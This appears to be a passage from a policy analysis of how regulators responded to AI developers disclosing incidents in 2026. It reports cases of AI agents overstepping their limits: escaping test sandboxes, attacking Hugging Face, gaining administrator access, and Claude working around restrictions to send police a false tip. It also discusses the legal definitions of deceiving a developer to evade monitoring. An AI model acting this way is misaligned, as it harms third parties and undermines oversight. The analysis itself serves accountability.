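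By the end of September, Anthropic had reported cases in which its agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude models acting on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

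In one of those cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

| What happened | When | When the developer told the public | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
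| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July | 21 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert | 27 June | 26 August | Other AI executives and 15 states had demanded more information |
| Claude sent police a false tip | July | 9 October | Axios had reported on 26 September that both companies were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents |

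Outside pressure therefore came before each of these disclosures, though it may not have caused all of them. The GitHub incident is harder to classify because OpenAI published it four days after Hugging Face's announcement, when OpenAI may already have known that its own agents were to blame.

### The states respond to OpenAI

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's first post, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced a letter from 15 states (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that it could run them safely (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They also suggested that OpenAI might have broken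 consumer protection and data privacy laws.

OpenAI was still testing the model, and Iowa Attorney General's Office's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) correctly describes an escape from a testing environment. Pennsylvania's announcement wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the model. The difference matters legally because consumer law most naturally covers things that people buy. To use it against an internal test, a state has to find a link to consumers, and the obvious one is whatever the company told them about its safety.

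Alabama took that route, announcing a subpoena on 24 August to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California, which had not signed the letter, opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

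By then, the undisclosed incidents were also causing trouble. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) links to a 24 September story about an OpenAI agent that tried to breach a government site in May while carrying out simple data-retrieval tasks. On 28 September, Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, citing the Axios report about tens of thousands of potential incidents. Many of these may turn out to be false alarms, but OpenAI had no published account of them to point to. Florida's request shows how a state can use incidents that a company hasn't explained.

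### The federal investigation came first

On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Judging by the reported dates, the companies' disclosures of their incidents did not prompt the investigation. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it began before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that it began even before the OpenAI model went rogue.

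CBS News reported that the FTC opened the investigation "this summer", which fits the other accounts if that means June or early July. The reports all followed a New York Post story and may share a source, so they are weaker confirmation than three independent reports would be. Still, none contradicts the order of events.

The FTC was also investigating METR, which tests models but doesn't sell them. This suggests that the agency's interest went beyond security incidents. Walker reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. An official who believes this may regard a developer's honest warning as lobbying.

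On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that they covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The companies' disclosures may well have shaped the FTC's questions, though they didn't start the investigation. The marketing materials would let the FTC compare what the companies promised with what they later admitted.

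Ferguson was already preparing the demands by 30 September, so Anthropic's post of 9 October did not prompt the demand Anthropic received. The post did lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that Ferguson co-chairs, to announce that every AI company must give immediate notice of incidents and fix them. The task force was responding to what Curi calls Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems (the quotation marks are hers). Less than two weeks before the announcement, the leading companies had signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to police themselves.

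Immediate notice would have helped the Philadelphia police only if Anthropic had detected the tip sooner, because part of the two-month delay came before detection. A notice rule needs to specify when the reporting period starts. Starting it at discovery again gives a company a reason not to look for incidents, while starting it when the incident happens means an honest company may break the rule without knowing.

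### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* combines several kinds of evidence, some arising from OpenAI's candour and some from its alleged lack of it. The division below is approximate because a few claims draw on more than one source.

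| Where the claim mainly comes from | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's publications | Its agents attacked Hugging Face. It removes safeguards during tests, missed warning signs in the weeks before and learned of the attack from its victim. |
| What OpenAI told the Attorney General | It lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. |
| Earlier safety promises | It assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own policies. |
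| Withheld information | It refused to give details of every incident it knew about. |

California also lists other attacks that OpenAI or third parties have found since July. The targets included databases of computer code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. In another case, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

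The top two rows show the legal cost of an admission (L in the vendor's formula). OpenAI's August report made it much easier for California to argue that the company had missed warnings. California might have obtained the same facts by subpoena, but that would have taken longer, and OpenAI could have contested each request.

The claim of deception, though, depends on earlier promises, so admitting a gap is most expensive for a company that has previously claimed not to have one. Suppose Larkfield states on its website that all its staff use a second login step, and later admits that its support staff don't. A state would sue over the website and use the admission as proof that it was false. If Larkfield had written "all staff except customer support", the admission would only repeat what customers had already read.

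More careful promises would not have ended the case, because California also alleges that OpenAI's testing was unfair and a public nuisance. Those claims concern what OpenAI did, regardless of what it told anyone.

OpenAI apparently gave the Attorney General a total of 80 cases without a full account of them. According to the complaint, it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. California suggests that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". Economists expect buyers to read silence with the same suspicion. The withheld details might have made the total less alarming, since some of the 80 cases may have been as minor as a model opening a forbidden web page. But readers who have only the total can't rule out 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

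Companies can have legitimate reasons for withholding details. The details could expose a victim's weaknesses, and companies often dispute the scope of a subpoena. But a company that wants credit for openness could release a simpler table with each case's date, the kind of system affected and a rating of the harm.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has "undertaken an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's statement from CNBC. In it, OpenAI lists a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a framework for disclosing further problems. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to.

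Both sides could be right, because OpenAI has published a great deal about one attack and California is complaining mostly about what it hasn't said about the others. Even the report on Hugging Face left some expert readers unsatisfied. One blogger complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that, unlike METR's analysis, the report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. Readers can therefore see that staff let the test continue after the June alert, but not why that seemed sensible to them.

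OpenAI also argues that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

### Deception and incident reporting in law

California's Unfair Competition Law bars unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed it. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in a shareholder lawsuit over false accounts or a False Claims Act case, where an honest mistake is a defence. The FTC applies a similar test to California's, but it usually can't fine a company for a first breach of its general ban on deception. It typically obtains an order, and fines follow if the company breaks it.

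Specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, as in the SolarWinds case, so OpenAI's risk will depend on its exact words. After the June alert, a promise that staff watch every test would be difficult to defend, unlike a general statement such as "We take security seriously."

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, money back for people and organisations that suffered losses, and an order to stop the practices. California courts have some freedom in how they count violations. Counting each of the 80 losses of control as one violation would bring the penalty to $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while counting a million people who saw a misleading promise would bring it to $2.5 billion. An order limiting OpenAI's tests could cost it more than a small fine, because it uses the tests to develop new models.

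Three states have also passed laws specifically about advanced AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act was not in force when the attack happened and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Arnold and Llerena, all three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define that term identically.

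Three of the four kinds of incident in that definition require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack may not qualify. The agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have used every available means to solve the task without trying to deceive anyone. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed the message board, and the board might strengthen the case for deception.

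Even if SB 53's reporting duty applied, the public would have learned little from it. The law generally gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report needs little more than the date and a short summary, and it is exempt from public records requests. OpenAI's blog post of 21 July probably contained as much as the law would have required, and it appeared within 15 days of Hugging Face's announcement.

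SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a developer that honestly believed its sandbox was secure, though the protection weakens once the developer's own software has raised an alert. Unlike the EPA's discount for polluters, the exception doesn't reduce the penalty for a failure the developer later reports. California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute in its title, and neither law has that good-faith exception.

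Arnold and Llerena predicted that as long as reporting stayed mostly voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They recommended a wider duty to report and giving officials the power to ask follow-up questions. They also recommended letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that governments could learn about problems without punishing whoever found them.

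### Was OpenAI singled out?

The FTC investigated both OpenAI and Anthropic and sent each a demand on the same day, but the states concentrated on OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known incident | A two-and-a-half-day attack on another company | A false tip to the police |
| Who announced it first | The victim | Anthropic |
| Federal response | Investigation and subpoena | Investigation, subpoena and a new notice rule for the whole industry |
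| State response | Letter from 15 states, subpoenas from Alabama and California, California's lawsuit | No comparable action in these cases |

Anthropic fared better than OpenAI, but not necessarily because it spoke before its victims did. The incidents were very different. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to California, while in Anthropic's case the police tip was one message that ended up as spam. OpenAI's disclosure also came almost three months earlier, which gave the states longer to act.

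California had its own reason to watch OpenAI because Attorney General Rob Bonta had approved the company's restructuring in 2025 and signed a binding agreement with it. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report by POLITICO. A breach a year later would look as if OpenAI had broken promises that Bonta had personally accepted. Florida had been suing OpenAI since June over other harms to consumers, so its request for an injunction added to an existing dispute.

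Anthropic had let METR examine its research in unusual depth, but METR published its findings in November, too late to influence the FTC's October demand. The comparison therefore can't show whether giving outsiders access protects a company.

### Customers

Whether customers punished either company is much harder to tell, because large AI contracts are mostly private and a customer that leaves may never explain why. Axios reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage. That is encouraging, since Hugging Face had as much reason as anyone to be angry. But Delangue spoke as the head of an affected company that also wanted to promote open cooperation on AI safety, not as a customer choosing a supplier.

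Many buyers had little reason to leave. The attack involved models running without their usual safeguards, and customers normally use released models with the safeguards on. Both companies had admitted to incidents, so a customer could not have escaped the problem by switching from one to the other. In the vendor's formula, w0, the chance of winning with a candid answer, falls less when the main rival has made a similar admission.

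New contract terms would be a more likely response than cancellation. After July, the hospitals could reasonably ask Larkfield to tell them within a few days if its model supplier's agents access their systems, and Larkfield would then need the same promise from the supplier. If such clauses became common after July, that would show that buyers had reacted to the disclosures, even if few switched suppliers.

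OpenAI voluntarily gave up some business. On 28 September, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests, Walker reports. The lost business came from the missed release, and it is unclear whether the announcement earned OpenAI any goodwill.

### Candour, or late and partial candour?

If the authorities were punishing candour, their charges would rest mainly on facts the companies volunteered, and the more open company would have fared worse. Some evidence supports this. California cites OpenAI's private count of 80 against the company, and the missed warnings in the state's complaint match those in the August report. Anthropic's own post led to a new federal rule within days.

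But OpenAI did not volunteer the most important fact. In its Hugging Face disclosure, it mostly admitted what was about to come out. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so the chance of exposure, p, was close to 1 whatever OpenAI did. Under EPA's policy, a polluter in that position would generally lose its discount, because somebody else had found the violation first.

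Late and partial disclosure explains more of the record. The 15 states demanded transparency, Florida relied on incidents that the companies had not explained, the Philadelphia police objected to the delay, and California devoted part of its complaint to the details it couldn't get. None of these complaints would make sense against a company that had reported everything promptly.

This reading doesn't explain everything either. The states also told OpenAI to stop the tests, and California wants a court to treat the tests as a nuisance. A company whose software attacked a stranger's computers for days would probably be sued even after a perfect disclosure. The harm itself may explain most of the states' response, though OpenAI's delays and omissions added to it. A fairer test would be a developer that reported a serious incident fully and quickly, before anybody else knew. The GitHub post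 comes closest, but that incident seems to have done little harm, so the lack of a strong reaction is hard to interpret.

If the judge in the California case threw out the claims about safety promises but let the nuisance claim continue based on the August report, other developers' lawyers would have a good argument for publishing less. If the case came to centre on the promises, it would be safer for developers to promise less and admit gaps earlier.

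The public record also leaves out any developer that successfully kept an incident secret. If a third company's agents broke into someone else's systems in July and nobody traced them, that company received no letter, subpoena or lawsuit, so it is missing from every comparison of how the authorities treated companies that disclosed incidents.
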